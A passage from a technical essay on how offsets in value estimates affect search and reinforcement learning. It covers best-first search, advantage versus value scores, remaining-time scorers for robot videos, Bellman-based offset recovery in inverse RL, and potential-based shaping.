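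Best-first search also extends R's children first, but P's children stay on the list. If a proof checker verifies every finished solution, the offset can slow the search, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't make the result incorrect. For example, if every node has two children and R's descendants all keep scores above 0.6 for ten levels, the program extends 2,046 of them before it returns to P.

We could avoid the offset by keeping the best child of each parent, much as RAFT's local ranking keeps the best response to each prompt. In this example, this method gives a 72 percent chance of success, nearly as good as the ideal beam. But it never abandons a bad parent, so it wastes more and more work as dead ends accumulate.

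Partial proofs can also differ in how much work remains. If a node has two open goals, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being proved, and both must be proved, the node's chance is 0.64. A node with one goal at 0.7 is the better choice, even though each goal in the first node looks easier. A scorer that rates goals one at a time therefore has to combine the ratings within each node before comparing nodes. The compiler had a similar problem when it added up different numbers of kernels.

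Even choosing between actions in one state can involve comparing states. The state's offset cancels when a program compares the actions' Q values. But a program that has only V has to predict the state each action leads to and compare those states, which may all have different offsets.

Huang and colleagues used their model this way. At each decision, a robot policy proposed four short sequences of actions and generated a video of what would follow from each. The model scored each video by how much the estimated remaining time fell between the first frame and the last. All four videos start from the same real frame, so with perfect estimates the subtraction wouldn't affect the choice. The subtraction helps when the model shifts all its estimates for one video up or down by the same amount, because that shift cancels. On two tasks, success rose from 67.5 percent to 80.0 percent with their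 model and to 72.5 percent with a rival scorer, Robometer. Each decision took about 1.44 seconds instead of 0.15.

### Scores for steps and scores for states

A model that scores the steps of a solution may estimate how much a step helped (its advantage) or how promising the resulting state is (its value). Suppose one step raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.40 and another, on a different branch, raises it from 0.80 to 0.85. A search that extends the node with the largest recent gain would pick the first, even though the second leads to a better state.

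Adding up the gains along a path solves this within one tree:

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)] = V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

All the nodes in a tree share the root s₀, so the total gain orders them as their values do. Averaging the gains over the steps doesn't preserve this order, because it penalizes long paths. The totals aren't comparable between trees. A problem that starts at 0.1 can gain up to 0.9, while one that starts at 0.8 can gain only 0.2, so ranking nodes from several problems by total gain would favour the hard problems.

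Many robot scorers report progress as a fraction of a trajectory, which doesn't show how much work is left. A plan that has completed 90 of 100 steps scores 90 percent with ten steps to go, while one that has completed 16 of 20 scores 80 percent with only four to go. The first plan scores higher, even though the second will finish sooner.

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on a benchmark that tests whether good, mediocre and failed attempts are ranked in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.704 for their estimate of remaining time and 0.292 for a version trained on progress alone. Other features of the training also contributed to the result. When they stopped shuffling the video frames, the correlation fell to 0.159, because the model could infer progress from a frame's position in the sequence.

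Progress scores can work well if they have a fixed endpoint. In *D&A*, one language model call describes the video without being given the task's instruction, and another writes a criterion for success and scores each moment against it. With Gemini 4 Argon, this reached 0.734 on the same benchmark. The written criterion fixes the endpoint, so a failed attempt can't score near 1 just because its video has ended.

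### Recovering a state's offset

If values come with unknown offsets, the links between successive states can help to recover them. For an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′,

Q(s,a) = r + γ · V(s′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. This is the *Bellman equation*. It connects the levels of neighbouring states, much as comparisons between responses to different prompts connect the levels of those prompts.

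In a simple chain, state X leads to Y and Y leads to the end. Each state has only one action, every step has a reward of −1, and γ is 1. The true values are −2 for X and −1 for Y, but a scorer with arbitrary offsets gives −7 and 4. The end has a value of zero because no rewards follow it, so the Bellman equation gives Y a value of −1 and then X a value of −2. The score for Y therefore needs a correction of −5, and the score for X needs +5. We can find both corrections from the rewards and one state of known value.

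The problem is harder if the rewards are unknown as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, try to infer the rewards behind an expert's behaviour. They assume that the expert prefers better actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/ε)

where ε sets how often the expert deviates from the best action. As with DPO, an offset b(s) cancels, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves each state's level free.

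To estimate b(s), they train a network that keeps the implied rewards small. For each recorded step it minimizes the square of

Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ · (V(s′) + b(s′))

plus a small penalty on b(s) itself, and it pushes the value of final states toward zero. The second half of the expression ties each state's offset to that of its successor.

But this rests on an assumption about rewards. Any choice of offsets satisfies the Bellman equation if we can define the rewards to match, and the method picks the offsets that make the rewards smallest. In the chain above, it could set every reward to zero and treat X, Y and the end as equally good. In the two-state example, with both actions leading straight to the end, it would choose offsets close to −0.875 and −0.25. This again centers the scores and erases the fact that one state is easier.

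Such errors are less serious for training a policy than they look, because wrong offsets change the inferred rewards in the same way as *potential-based shaping*. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of an attempt. In the discounted sum over the rest of the attempt, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s). Every action value in state s therefore changes by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. If Φ equals V, the new action values are the advantages.

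In practice, shaping can still greatly affect how well an algorithm learns. When Huang and colleagues trained robots offline with a reward only for finishing, the average success rate was 22.5 percent. Using their value estimates as Φ raised it to 82.5 percent, and using Robometer's raised it to 63.8 percent. Chen and colleagues found that removing the offset network worsened results on all the tasks they tested, although the error should cancel under ideal training. It may not cancel in their method because the method clips extreme rewards, which large offsets would make more common. With the network, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative.

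That correlation concerns rewards, so it doesn't show that the state values are accurate enough to choose between branches of a search. A direct check is to run the policy to the end from a few states and count the successes. With 25 runs from a state whose true success rate is 50 percent, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Twenty-five runs are enough to tell the easy state from the hard one, but telling E1 from E2 would take hundreds.
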